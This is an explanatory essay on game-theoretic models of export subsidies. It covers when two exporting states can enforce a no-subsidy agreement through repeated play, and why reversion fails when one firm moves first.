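# Enforcing no-subsidy agreements when the leading state cannot punish

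## Why two exporting states subsidise and would both rather stop

An export subsidy is money a government pays to one of its own firms for goods the firm sells abroad. Governments have quarrelled over these subsidies for decades. Canada and Brazil, for instance, began accusing each other of subsidising civil aircraft in 1996, according to Wang's *Export Subsidy Competition and the WTO Agreement* (2003). The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, prohibits export subsidies on manufactured goods and lets an injured member retaliate.

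Two exporting states can each have a good reason to subsidise their firms, yet both end up poorer when they do. Both would then gain from a no-subsidy agreement, the result of which trade economists call "free trade". If no court can compel sovereign states to keep such an agreement, it lasts only while they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. In the usual theory, that loss comes from the threat of renewed subsidies. But in some markets one firm commits its output before its rival does, and that firm's government gains nothing by subsidising, so its threat to resume subsidies is hardly credible.

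### The third-market model

The standard account comes from Brander and Spencer's 1984 working paper *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 1985. In a textbook competitive market, an export subsidy benefits foreign buyers at the exporting country's expense, and a country large enough to move the world price should tax its exports. Brander and Spencer argue that governments subsidise anyway because some industries have only a few firms and prices that stay above cost, so each extra sale earns a profit that one country can take from another.

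The model has two firms from two countries. The firms make the same good and sell it only in a third country, so economists call this a third-market model. Nobody at home buys the good, so each state's welfare is its firm's profit minus the subsidy the state pays. Each government first sets a subsidy per unit exported. The firms see both subsidies and then choose how much to produce, and the price falls until buyers take the whole output.

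The order in which the firms choose their output matters a great deal. In a simultaneous-move (Cournot) market, each firm chooses without seeing the other's output. In a sequential-move (Stackelberg) market, the leading firm commits to its output first, and the following firm observes it and responds. Brander and Spencer assumed simultaneous moves, and so do all the calculations below.

Suppose the price equals a constant *a* minus total output, both firms have the same unit cost *c*, and *a* − *c* = 12. If the firms together sell *Q* units, each unit earns 12 − *Q* above cost. A firm that expects its rival to produce *q* maximises its profit by producing (12 − *q*)/2. Both firms maximise profit at once only when each produces 4. Total output is then 8, the margin over cost is 4, and each firm earns 16. With no subsidies to pay, each state also gets 16.

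### How a transfer can make a country richer

A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to shareholders in the same country, which does not by itself make the country richer. Any national gain has to come from the rival firm's reaction.

Suppose government A pays its firm 3 per unit and government B pays nothing. The subsidy lowers firm A's effective cost by 3, so its best output against any rival output *q* rises to (15 − *q*)/2. Firm B expects firm A to produce more and the price to fall, so it cuts its own output. In the new equilibrium, firm A produces 6 units and firm B produces 3, with a margin of 3 per unit. Firm A collects that margin plus the subsidy of 3 on each unit, for a total of 36. Subtracting the 18 paid by the treasury leaves state A with 18, up from 16, while state B drops to 9.

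State A gains from the subsidy only because firm B cuts its output. Had firm B kept producing 4, firm A would have produced 5.5, the margin would have fallen to 2.5, and state A would have ended with 13.75 after paying the subsidy, less than it would have had without the subsidy.

The subsidy makes 6 firm A's best reply when firm B produces 3. Without the subsidy, firm A could not get the same result by announcing that it would produce 6. If firm B believed the announcement and cut back to 3, firm A would do better to produce 4.5, which would earn it 20.25 instead of 18. Firm B can work that out, so it would not cut back. Brander (1995) explains in *Strategic Trade Policy* that the subsidy commits the home firm to more aggressive behaviour, and this commitment induces the foreign firm to produce less.

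The government must also be able to commit to the subsidy. If it could quietly cancel the subsidy after firm B had settled on 3 units but before its own firm had produced, it would want to, and if firm B expected that, it would not change its output. Brander and Spencer assume the government is credible, suggesting in a footnote that its credibility may rest on a reputation it wants to keep. This assumption is fairly strong, but not unreasonable for a subsidy written into law.

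The outputs of 6 and 3 are exactly what the two firms would produce without subsidies if firm A chose its output first and firm B responded. Brander and Spencer proved that, generally in their model, the best subsidy by one government alone moves the firms to the outputs of a leader and a follower. The subsidy gives the government's firm the advantage of going first, so a government whose firm already goes first gains nothing by subsidising it.

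### What happens when both governments subsidise

Government B can make the same calculation. If a government's own subsidy is *s* and its rival's is *r*, the home firm sells (12 + 2*s* − *r*)/3 units at a margin of (12 − *s* − *r*)/3, and the state's welfare is the product of the two. The subsidy that maximises welfare is (12 − *r*)/4. *Export Subsidies and Timing of Decision-Making* (Hamada, 2006) derives this best-reply rule, applied here to the example's numbers.

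The rule gives a subsidy of 3 when the rival's subsidy is zero and 2.5 when it is 2. It gives a positive subsidy whenever the rival's is below 12, the level at which an unsubsidised home firm would sell nothing. So some subsidy is better than none whenever the home firm could still sell something without one.

When both governments pay a subsidy of 2.4, each is making its best reply to the other. Each firm then produces 4.8, the margin is 2.4, and each state nets 11.52. This is the one-round equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium), in which neither government gains by changing its subsidy alone if they play the game once. The table gives state A's payoff first in each cell.

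| | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not subsidise** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **A subsidises** | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Subsidising earns A 18 rather than 16 if B abstains, and 11.52 rather than 9 if B subsidises. It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. Wang proves the same for the general linear case, including firms with different costs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both governments subsidise and each gets 11.52, although each would get 16 if both abstained.

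Subsidising is "dominant" here only in the sense that it beats abstaining. No single rate is best against every rate the rival might set, since the best rate falls as the rival's rises. The 9 in the table is what a state gets if it abstains and its rival, knowing this, raises its own rate to 3. If the rival stayed at 2.4, the abstaining state would get 10.24. Both figures are below the 11.52 it gets when both states subsidise at 2.4, so the equilibrium holds on either reading.

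A no-subsidy agreement takes the two exporting states only part of the way to a cartel, and they would do better still by taxing their exports. Brander and Spencer point out that if the states could bind each other, they would set a tax that made their firms together sell only as much as a monopolist would. In the example, a tax of 3 per unit cuts each firm's output to 3 and gives each state 18.

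The dilemma arises only under several conditions, one of which is that the two firms have similar costs. Wang shows that a state with a sufficiently efficient firm is better off in the subsidy war than under the agreement. If firm A's unit cost in the example falls by 4 and firm B's stays the same, state A gets 44.44 and state B gets 7.11 without subsidies. When both subsidise, state A gets 46.08 and state B gets 1.28. State A prefers the subsidy war once the cost gap passes about 3.3, which is more than a quarter of *a* − *c* for the costlier firm. That is a large gap, so the dilemma still arises with ordinary cost differences between firms.

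Another condition is that firms compete in quantities. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986, as Brander recounts, that if firms set prices, a government does best to tax its exporter. The tax commits the home firm to a higher price, the rival raises its own, and both earn more. Brander considers the two kinds of competition equally plausible descriptions of real industries, and concludes that it may be hard to tell in a given case even whether a subsidy or a tax is the right policy. The third-market model's implications for no-subsidy agreements therefore apply to industries where firms commit to quantities, or to something that works like a quantity.

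The example has so far assumed that a unit of subsidy costs the state exactly one unit, but the taxes that fund it also distort work and investment. Brander cites research that puts the full cost of a dollar of public money between 1.17 and 1.56 dollars. In the example, a first small subsidy pays for itself only if that figure is below 4/3. Above 4/3, neither government wants to subsidise and no agreement is needed. The published range includes values on both sides of 4/3, so the temptation to subsidise is less certain than the basic model suggests. The same arithmetic applies if foreigners own part of the firm, because the state then pays the whole subsidy but keeps only part of the profit.

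### Who loses when the subsidies stop

The calculation so far leaves out the people who buy the goods. Economists measure their gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In the example, it equals half the square of total output.

| | No subsidies | One state subsidises | Both subsidise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 8 | 9 | 9.6 |
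| Price minus unit cost | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Two exporting states together | 32 | 27 | 23.04 |
| Buyers | 32 | 40.5 | 46.08 |
| Everyone | 64 | 67.5 | 69.12 |

Buyers gain from every subsidy, and when both states subsidise, buyers gain more than the exporting states lose, so total welfare rises from 64 to 69.12. Without subsidies, the two firms have the market to themselves and produce only 8 units, when 12 would bring the price down to cost. The subsidies raise output part of the way to 12. Wang proves that total welfare rises for linear demand generally, but notes that his model leaves out any distortion the subsidies cause inside the exporting countries. An agreement to stop subsidising would leave the two exporting states 8.96 better off in total and the buyers 14.08 worse off.

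The firms also lose from an agreement. Each firm's profit, including the subsidy, is 23.04 in the subsidy war and 16 under the agreement. Taxpayers are worse off in the subsidy war. The model assumes that a government gives equal weight to firms and taxpayers, so how gains and losses are split between them doesn't affect its choice. A government that gives more weight to exporters than to taxpayers will find the agreement less attractive than the table suggests.

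The buyers' government can also set a tariff. Brander and Spencer modelled it doing so at the same time as the exporters set their subsidies, and found that with linear demand and constant costs its best tariff per unit equals the sum of the two subsidies. The subsidies raise its tariff revenue by about 30 per cent. When the buyers' government sets a tariff in the running example, each exporting state gets 9 without subsidies and only 5.88 with them. Each exporter would still gain 3.12 if both stopped, compared with 4.48 when there is no tariff.

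The WTO's ban therefore looks odd, because it prohibits something that raises world welfare. Collie (1997), in *Bilateralism Is Good*, studied a version of the game with many countries and found that lower subsidies help the exporting states and hurt the importing ones, but may raise world welfare if governments fund subsidies with distorting taxes. The same reasoning is one way to justify a ban.

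The strength of this argument depends on the number of exporters. With two exporters and the example's demand curve, the subsidy war never lowers total welfare, because governments that find public money expensive also subsidise less. Even when raising a unit of revenue costs 1.30, total welfare stays slightly above its no-subsidy level of 64. With a third identical exporter, the war makes the world worse off if that cost is between about 1.20 and 1.50. At 1.30, total welfare falls from 67.5 to about 67.0. The argument is therefore sound, but in this simple setting the gain from a ban is small and requires more than two competing exporters.

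In *Strategic Export Subsidies and Reciprocal Trade Agreements*, Bagwell and Staiger (1997) wrote that, on the arguments then available, one could read the subsidy limits in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO, as an inefficient victory of exporting governments over importing ones. They offered an efficiency rationale for limiting subsidies in one special case, a market with room for only one profitable firm. According to Wang's summary of their result, competing subsidies in such a market can hurt buyers and the world as a whole when fixed costs are small enough.

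DeRemer (2022), in *How Economic Interests Explain the Pattern of Subsidy Restrictions*, argues that the third-market model explains why two exporters would agree to stop subsidising but cannot by itself explain a multilateral rule, because it yields an agreement only when the importers who benefit from cheap goods are missing from the negotiation. Nor does the model explain why the United States has objected for decades to subsidies on goods that Americans import. DeRemer does find one agreement that fits the model. From 1962, thirteen developed countries limited export subsidies on manufactured goods but not on primary products such as farm goods, as one would expect if manufacturing exporters were colluding at their customers' expense. Australia, an exporter of primary products, had complained as early as 1955 about the contrast between a ban on subsidies for manufactures and weak limits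 on subsidies for everything else.

Buyers benefit each time an exporter cheats, so they have no reason to report it, let alone punish it. Each exporter gains 2 in any round in which it cheats and the other does not. Brander and Spencer concluded that international rules against subsidies will need regular reinforcement to survive. Enforcement falls to the two exporting states, and in the third-market model their only tool for this is the subsidy itself.

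## How the threat of renewed subsidies enforces an agreement

In a single round, each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. But governments usually set subsidies repeatedly, so each can base this year's subsidy on what the other paid last year. A government that breaks the agreement may then lose more in later rounds than it gains from the breach. Balboa, Daughety and Reinganum (2001), in *Market Structure and the Demand for Free Trade*, treat repeated interaction as the familiar remedy for the subsidy dilemma when firms choose output simultaneously, and find that it fails when one firm moves first.

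### The repeated game

Suppose the two states in the running example have agreed to stop subsidising. In each round, the governments choose their subsidies at the same time, so neither can react to the other until the next round. The firms then see both subsidies, decide how much to produce, and sell it. Before the next round, each government knows every subsidy the other has paid so far.

The simplest way to enforce the agreement is a trigger strategy, in which a government pays no subsidy until either side breaches the agreement, and then switches to a punishment. The usual punishment is reversion, a return to the one-round equilibrium. In the example, both governments pay 2.4 per unit in every round after the breach.

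If state A decides to break the agreement, its best subsidy is 3, because state B is still paying nothing. The payoffs per round are then:

| | Before the breach | Round of the breach | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A if it keeps the agreement | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| State A if it breaks the agreement | 16 | 18 | 11.52 |
| State B if A breaks the agreement | 16 | 9 | 11.52 |

State A gains 2 once and then loses 4.48 in every later round.

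State A is unlikely to escape the punishment by subsidising in secret. A subsidy benefits State A only if the rival, firm B, responds to it, so firm B must be able to see any subsidy worth paying, and it has a strong incentive to tell its own government.

### How patient a government must be

Whether the breach pays depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a government puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A loss of 4.48 counts as 4.48δ if it comes one round from now, 4.48δ² if it comes two rounds from now, and so on. These losses add up to 4.48δ/(1 − δ). State A keeps the agreement if that sum is at least as large as the 2 it would gain:

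2 ≤ 4.48δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 2/6.48 ≈ 0.31.

The same steps work for any payoffs. Let *C* be what a state gets in each round by keeping the agreement, *D* what it gets in the round when it breaks the agreement, and *N* what it gets in each round of reversion. The critical discount factor is then

(*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

Brumand and Shahbazi (2019), in *Strategic Export Subsidies under Product Differentiation*, derive the same expression and also get 0.31 when the two firms have identical goods and costs.

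This condition is easy to meet. A government that can respond after a year and discounts the future at about 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.95. The later losses from breaking the agreement are then worth about 85, against a gain of 2. The discount factor can also include the chance that the game stops, because the market disappears or the government loses office. If that chance is one in two each year, the discount factor falls to about 0.48, and the later losses are still worth about twice the gain. A slower response has the same effect as a lower discount factor, since the government that breaks the agreement keeps its gain for longer.

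In the example, a single round of renewed subsidies, followed by a return to the agreement, can be enough to deter a breach without an endless subsidy war. The breaker loses 4.48δ, which outweighs the gain of 2 whenever δ is at least about 0.45.

The game must not have a last round that both governments know in advance. In a known last round, neither would have anything to lose later, so both would subsidise. Neither could then lose anything by cheating in the round before, since both will subsidise in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the standard result for a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, but they add that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate anyway if the game is long. One explanation they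 discuss is that players are slightly unsure of each other's motives. Even a small chance that the other side would retaliate against its own interest can make a threat believable. The repeated game without a last round is probably the better description of an export market with no scheduled end.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives a usable answer only if *N* is below *C*, meaning that the subsidy war leaves the state that broke the agreement worse off than the agreement did. If *N* equals *C*, the critical discount factor is 1, which a government reaches only if it cares about the distant future as much as about today. If *N* is above *C*, the state gains from the breach in the first round and from the "punishment" in every later round. Making that government more patient would not help, because it would then give more weight to the later gains.

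The formula also contains only the breaker's payoffs. It applies only if the other government will resume its subsidies after a breach. If that government would rather not, it won't carry out the threat, and the breaker will never get *N*.

Reversion meets this requirement automatically. Once state A pays 2.4, state B gets 11.52 by paying 2.4 itself and only 10.24 by paying nothing, so it would subsidise even if it didn't want to punish A. The same is true of reverting to any one-round equilibrium, because each player's action there is already its best reply to the others'. This is why reversion became the standard punishment after Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). As Fudenberg and Maskin state his result, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-round equilibrium does. They note that Friedman checked only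 that no player gains by departing from the plan, but that his strategies also meet the stricter test of being worth following after a breach.

Punishments harsher than reversion to the subsidy war can sustain more agreements, but the punisher may need a further reason to carry them out. With reversion, the only remaining condition is that both states prefer the agreement to the war.

### When one firm has much lower costs

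The threat of renewed subsidies may not enforce an agreement, because, as Wang showed, a state with a much more efficient firm is better off in a subsidy war than under a no-subsidy agreement. *Profit-Shifting Export Subsidies and the Sustainability of Free Trade* (Collie, 1993) had already found this, and also showed that an agreement can last if the two countries are sufficiently similar and patient.

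We can use the example to find the cost gap at which patience is no longer enough to sustain the agreement. If *a* − *c* stays at 12 for the low-cost firm and its rival's unit cost is *g* higher, the low-cost state gets (12 + *g*)²/9 under the agreement and 2(12 + 2*g*)²/25 in the subsidy war. These formulas follow from Hamada's solution for firms with unequal costs.

| Rival's extra unit cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
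|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost state under the agreement | 16 | 18.78 | 21.78 | 25 |
| Low-cost state in the subsidy war | 11.52 | 15.68 | 20.48 | 25.92 |
| Low-cost state's critical discount factor | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.68 | none |
| High-cost state's critical discount factor | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The low-cost state's two payoffs are equal when the gap is about 2.6. Beyond that, it prefers the war. (The earlier threshold of 3.3 is the same condition, with *a* − *c* set at 12 for the high-cost firm instead. In both cases the low-cost firm's margin *a* − *c* is about 28 per cent larger than its rival's.)

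The low-cost state wins a subsidy war because its rival has little reason to subsidize. With a cost gap of 3, the low-cost state pays a subsidy of 3.6 and the high-cost state only 0.6, since a subsidy earns little for a firm that sells little. The low-cost firm's sales rise from 5 under the agreement to 7.2, while its rival's fall from 2 to 1.2. The low-cost state earns less on each unit than under the agreement, but the extra sales more than make up for it.

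A more patient government keeps the agreement at wider gaps, but only up to a limit. A government with a discount factor of 0.5 stops keeping it at a gap of about 1.4, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 stops at about 2.5. Even an infinitely patient government would not keep it beyond a gap of 2.6. The high-cost state becomes easier to deter as the gap grows, but this does not save the agreement, because both states have to want it.

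Brumand and Shahbazi calculate that a state prefers a subsidy war once its firm's competitiveness index is more than 2.15 times its rival's, and they report Collie's own figure as more than twice. For identical goods, the index is proportional to what the firm would sell if nobody subsidised. The threshold in the example matches their calculation, since a cost gap of 2.6 gives unsubsidised sales of about 4.87 and 2.27, a ratio of 2.15. A state therefore stops wanting the agreement when its firm would have more than about 68 per cent of the market without subsidies.

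The main case of interest is goods that are not identical, with similarity measured from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. Both obstacles to an agreement shrink as the goods become less alike. At a similarity of 0.5, a state prefers a subsidy war only if its firm is about seven times as competitive as its rival, and the critical discount factor for equally competitive firms drops from 0.31 to 0.13.

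This is because the states have less to fight over. In the running example with goods at 0.5, a state would gain only about 0.10 from a breach, compared with 2 when goods are identical, and would lose about 0.70 in each round of the war, compared with 4.48. The gain from a breach falls proportionally more than the punishment, so the agreement is easier to keep, though it is also worth much less. An agreement between similar firms is therefore hardest to keep when goods are identical, as the running example assumes, and even then it is not very hard.

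A state that leads because its costs are lower can thus easily punish its rival. With a cost gap of 3, the subsidy war cuts the high-cost state's payoff from 4 to 0.72 and slightly raises the low-cost state's payoff, so the low-cost state may not want an agreement at all. A state that leads by moving first has the opposite problem, because it wants an agreement but has no threat to enforce it with.

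Which state is reluctant also depends on what other policies the governments can use. In *Trade Wars under Oligopoly*, Collie (2019) considered a trade war in which two countries use import tariffs as well as export subsidies. When the firms differ enough, the country with the *less* competitive firm may win, probably because it imports a lot from its rival and so has more to gain from taxing those imports. The agreement faces much the same difficulty, since one side no longer fears reversion, but we can't conclude in general that the stronger exporter will refuse.

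### Why forgiveness weakens the threat

Even between identical firms, reversion has a weakness. Suppose state A has broken the agreement and the subsidy war is about to begin. Each state can expect 11.52 a round from the war, but would get 16 if they called it off and went back to the agreement. State B lost 7 in the round of the breach and can't get that back by fighting, so it would do better to forgive the breach.

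If state A expects state B to reason this way, it loses nothing by breaching the agreement. It can collect 18, apologise, return to the agreement and breach it again later. State B can see this too, so the agreement may collapse because neither side has an interest in carrying out the threat that enforces it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to trigger strategies in general. They thought it inconsistent to claim that two players can sustain cooperation but would abandon it forever because one of them once cheated. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leaves the players facing a future that is worse for both of them than another future the same agreement allows. Reversion fails this test because both states prefer 16 each to 11.52 each. Cutting the war to a single round does not fix the problem, since both would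 still prefer to skip that round.

One could object that a government angered by a breach might fight even at a loss. Farrell and Maskin accept that history can decide which of the two players gets the worse deal from then on, but they doubt that it can make both accept a deal that neither wants.

The standard answer is to use a punishment that hurts only the breaker. In the round after its breach, state A pays no subsidy while state B pays 3. State B gets 18, state A gets 9, and then both go back to the agreement. The plan works if three things are true:

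- **State B must not want to forgive.** It gets 18 from the punishment and would get 16 by waiving it, so it has no reason to listen to an apology.
- **State A must accept the punishment.** If it refuses, the best it can do is pay a subsidy of 2.25, which brings it 10.125 instead of 9. But the punishment then starts again in the next round and costs it 7, so refusing pays only if its discount factor is below about 0.16.
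- **The punishment must deter the breach.** State A gains 2 now and loses 7 in the next round, so the breach does not pay if its discount factor is at least 2/7, or about 0.29.

The agreement therefore survives renegotiation at a discount factor of 0.29, slightly below the 0.31 that endless reversion requires. State A loses more in a round when only state B subsidises than in a round when both do, and state B gains instead of losing too. Similarly, the World Trade Organization's retaliation rule entitles only the injured member to retaliate.

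Farrell and Maskin generalise this idea. Sufficiently patient players can keep an agreement despite renegotiation if each of them can be punished in a way that meets two conditions. The offender must be worse off than under the agreement, even if it cheats on the punishment as well as it can, and the other player must be at least as well off as under the agreement. In the example, the offender gets at most 10.125 by cheating on the punishment, compared with 16 under the agreement, while the other government gets 18. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stronger conditions. The subsidy example does not depend on the repair, since one can check each government's incentives directly.

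The test is harder to pass in some other settings, especially when an agreement favours one side. Under Farrell and Maskin's conditions, two identical firms that set quantities can share a monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If the firms set prices, each must get almost a third. Still, *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) showed that in nearly all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have at least one agreement that wastes nothing and passes the test.

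Farrell and Maskin also propose a stricter test, which rejects an agreement if the players could renegotiate to another one that passes the basic test and is better for both. If the two governments can tax exports as well as subsidise them, the no-subsidy agreement fails this test. Both states would prefer the joint export tax of 3 per unit, which is more profitable for them at their customers' expense, and sufficiently patient governments could enforce it with the same kind of one-sided punishment.

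Economists have not settled on one account of renegotiation, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls it a longstanding challenge. Some accounts are more favorable to ordinary reversion. Farrell and Maskin describe work by de Marzo in which either player can at any time insist on returning to the original plan, including its punishments. In a related version by Asheim, forgiving is risky because the other side may pretend to agree, cheat during the truce, and then insist on the original rules, which do not punish cheating in that situation. A written treaty might work this way if governments find it awkward to ignore terms they have signed.

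The objection therefore weakens the simplest form of the threat but does not rule out enforcement. For similar firms in a simultaneous-move market, a one-sided punishment works at almost any plausible discount factor. It relies on state B getting more by subsidising than by abstaining while state A does not subsidise. In this market, the same condition holds whichever state is injured.

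## Why the leading state's best subsidy is zero

In a simultaneous-move market, either state can profitably punish the other, because each gains by subsidising while the other abstains. Balboa and colleagues found that this is not true when one firm commits to its output before its rival. The leading state then does best by paying no subsidy, whatever the following state pays. The following state still gains by subsidising, and is better off when the agreement collapses than when it holds.

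### What changes when one firm moves first

The two governments still choose their subsidies at the same time, and both firms see both rates. But now the leading firm commits to its output, and the following firm sees that output before choosing its own.

A firm can end up going first for reasons unrelated to its size or costs. Balboa and colleagues give the example of a firm that pays for a marketing department to measure demand, which changes from one period to the next. Its rival can save that expense by waiting to see how much the informed firm produces and inferring from that whether demand is high or low. Similarly, one firm may run a research laboratory while the other waits and copies its improvements. Balboa's coauthors, Daughety and Reinganum, had shown in 1994 that firms that start out identical can settle into these roles. Balboa and colleagues leave such investments out of their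 trade model, in which both firms know demand and costs and one simply goes first.

In the running example without subsidies, the following firm's best reply to an output of *q* is (12 − *q*)/2. The leading firm knows this, so it expects that producing *q* will give it a margin over cost of (12 − *q*)/2 and a profit of *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is largest when *q* is 6. The following firm then produces 3, the margin is 3, and the leading state gets 18 while the following state gets 9. The leading firm reaches this outcome without a subsidy, whereas when both firms moved at once, state A could reach it only by paying its firm 3 per unit.

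### Why the leading state has nothing to add

When firms move simultaneously, a subsidy works by giving the home firm a commitment it cannot make for itself. A leading firm does not need this help, because it commits to an output that its rival can see and accounts for the rival's response when choosing it.

Balboa and colleagues prove this using the envelope theorem. Under this theorem, a very small change to a choice that is already the best one has almost no effect on the chooser's payoff, much as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes your height.

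Call the leading state's subsidy *s*₁, the following state's subsidy *s*₂ and the leading firm's output *q*₁. Suppose the leading state raises *s*₁ by a tiny amount. This has three effects on its payoff:

- The firm receives slightly more on each of its *q*₁ units, and the treasury pays exactly that much more. The two cancel.
- The firm produces slightly more, and its rival cuts back. By the envelope theorem, this leaves the firm's profit practically unchanged, because the firm had already picked the most profitable output with its rival's response in mind.
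- The treasury pays the subsidy on the extra units as well. This costs *s*₁ times the increase in output.

Only the last effect remains, so the rate at which the leading state's payoff *w*₁ changes with its subsidy is

∂*w*₁/∂*s*₁ = −*s*₁ × ∂*q*₁/∂*s*₁.

A higher subsidy always raises the firm's output, so this expression is zero only when *s*₁ is zero. If the state is paying a subsidy, the expression is negative and the state gains by cutting the subsidy. If the state is taxing its exports (a negative subsidy), the expression is positive and the state gains by cutting the tax. The following state's subsidy, *s*₂, changes how much the leading firm sells but doesn't change the leading state's best policy.

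The argument also relies on the following firm seeing the leading firm's output before choosing its own. If the firms moved simultaneously, firm B would need to know firm A's subsidy to predict how much firm A will produce. Once firm B can see that output, the subsidy behind it no longer matters to firm B. The leading state can therefore influence the following firm only by changing its own firm's output, and its own firm already chooses the most profitable output given how the following firm will respond.

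When the firms move simultaneously, the same calculation has one more term, the gain from firm B's cutback. Firm A ignores this gain when choosing its output because it treats firm B's output as fixed. In the example, each unit added to the subsidy rate makes firm B produce a third of a unit less. A small first subsidy therefore raises what firm A earns on each of its 4 units by a third of the subsidy rate, so state A gains 4/3 of the rate in total. This gain is the only reason to subsidise, and it is already part of firm A's profit when firm A moves first.

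In the sequential-move example, the leading firm produces 6 + *s*₁ − *s*₂/2, and the leading state's payoff comes to

*w*₁ = (6 − *s*₂/2)²/2 − *s*₁²/2.

The two subsidies enter separately. Whatever the following state does, a subsidy of *s*₁ costs the leading state *s*₁²/2.

| Leading state's subsidy | Its payoff if the rival pays 0 | If the rival pays 2 | If the rival pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12.5 | 8 |
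| 1 | 17.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 8 | 3.5 |

Zero is best in every column, so it is the leading state's best subsidy whatever rate the rival sets. This dominance is stronger than in the simultaneous-move market, where some subsidy always beat none but the best rate depended on the rival's. According to Balboa and colleagues, the result does not depend on linear demand or constant costs, as long as each player's best choice can be found with ordinary calculus.

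Balboa and colleagues credit Eaton and Grossman's 1986 article with coming closest to the result. Eaton and Grossman described each firm by its conjecture, which is how it expects its rival to respond if it changes its own output. A conjecture is "consistent" if the rival would respond that way, and a firm with a consistent conjecture behaves like a firm that moves first. On the way to another result, Eaton and Grossman found that a government whose firm has a consistent conjecture should neither tax nor subsidise it. They then considered the case where both firms have consistent conjectures, in which neither government intervenes and free trade is an equilibrium. Balboa and colleagues instead studied one leader and one follower, where free trade is not an equilibrium because the following state subsidises. They then asked whether repeated dealings could restore free trade.

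### What the following state does

The following state knows that the leading state will pay nothing. If the following state pays a subsidy of *s*₂ per unit, its firm sells 3 + 3*s*₂/4 units at a margin of 3 − *s*₂/4. Units times margin is largest when *s*₂ is 4.

A subsidy of 4 raises the following firm's reply to any given output by 2 units. The leading firm sees the subsidy before it commits, so it expects this increase. If it still produced 6 units, its rival would produce 5, the margin would fall to 1, and it would earn only 6. It does better to cut its output to 4. Its rival then produces 6, the margin is 2, and the leading firm earns 8.

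| | No subsidies | One-round equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per unit (leading, following) | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Output (leading, following) | 6, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Price minus unit cost | 3 | 2 |
| Firm's profit, including subsidy (leading, following) | 18, 9 | 8, 36 |
| State's payoff (leading, following) | 18, 9 | 8, 12 |
| Buyers | 40.5 | 50 |

To push its firm back up to 6 units, the leading state would have to pay a subsidy of 2 per unit, which would lower its payoff from 8 to 6. The payoff would fall because the firm's reduced output was already the best response available.

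The following state pays a higher subsidy than either state would in the simultaneous-move market, where the best rate is 3 against an abstaining rival and 2.4 when both subsidise. It pays more because each unit of its subsidy makes the leading firm cut output by half a unit, compared with a third of a unit when the firms move at once. The leading firm has the advantage of moving before its rival, but the following state's government sets its subsidy before either firm moves, which takes back much of that advantage.

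Balboa and colleagues assume that the two goods are at least slightly different, so their formulas cover identical goods only as a limit. Hamada solved the case of identical goods directly and got the same subsidies and payoffs. He describes the leading firm as ending up producing as if it were the follower. This is roughly right, but in the example it produces 4, the amount each firm would sell if they moved at the same time without subsidies, rather than the follower's 3. When the goods are less alike, subsidies affect payoffs less, but the two states' interests still conflict. At a similarity of 0.5, the following state's best subsidy is only 0.68. It raises the following state's payoff from 22.22 to 22.34 and lowers the leading state's from 23.14 to 22.28.

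Lower costs do not help a leading state either. In Hamada's solution for firms with unequal costs, the leading state's best subsidy is still zero. If the following firm's unit cost is 2 higher, the following state's best subsidy is 2, which raises its own payoff from 2.25 to 3 and cuts the leading state's from 24.5 to 18. With identical goods, the following state always gains a third by subsidising, until the cost gap reaches 4 and its firm can no longer sell anything without a subsidy. The leading state always loses. So a state whose firm has lower costs and moves first still wants the agreement. It may prefer the subsidy war if its firm has much lower costs but does not move first.

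### Why a return to subsidies rewards the state that cheats

The leading state pays no subsidy whether the agreement holds or collapses, so reversion does not change its behaviour. The following state gets 9 under the agreement and 12 after it collapses, so reversion leaves it better off. The threat of reversion is useless because of this gain, rather than because the leading state's behaviour stays the same.

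Balboa and colleagues argue that the leading state has no credible punishment to revert to because zero is its dominant strategy. The conclusion is correct, but dominance alone does not defeat a trigger strategy. In the simultaneous-move market, subsidising is dominant for both governments, and this helps enforce the agreement because each can be sure the other will resume its subsidies after a breach. The threat works there because resumed subsidies would cut the breaker's payoff from 16 to 11.52.

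The formula for the critical discount factor shows where the sequential-move market differs.

| | Either state, simultaneous moves | Leading state | Following state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agreement | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Best available in the round of a breach | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Each round of reversion | 11.52 | 8 | 12 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.31 | 0 | none |

The leading state has no reason to break the agreement, because it already gets 18, the most it can get. The following state gains 3 in the round when it breaks the agreement and 3 in every later round, so it will break the agreement whatever its discount factor. Greater patience makes the breach more attractive.

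In this model, the following state gains when the agreement ends because the leading state pays no subsidy with or without it. The following state could still pay nothing and get the same 9, so it can't be worse off than under the agreement, and it does better because it has a better option. Balboa and colleagues note that this step requires no particular demand or cost curve. A state cannot punish by reversion if the agreement only requires what it would have done anyway.

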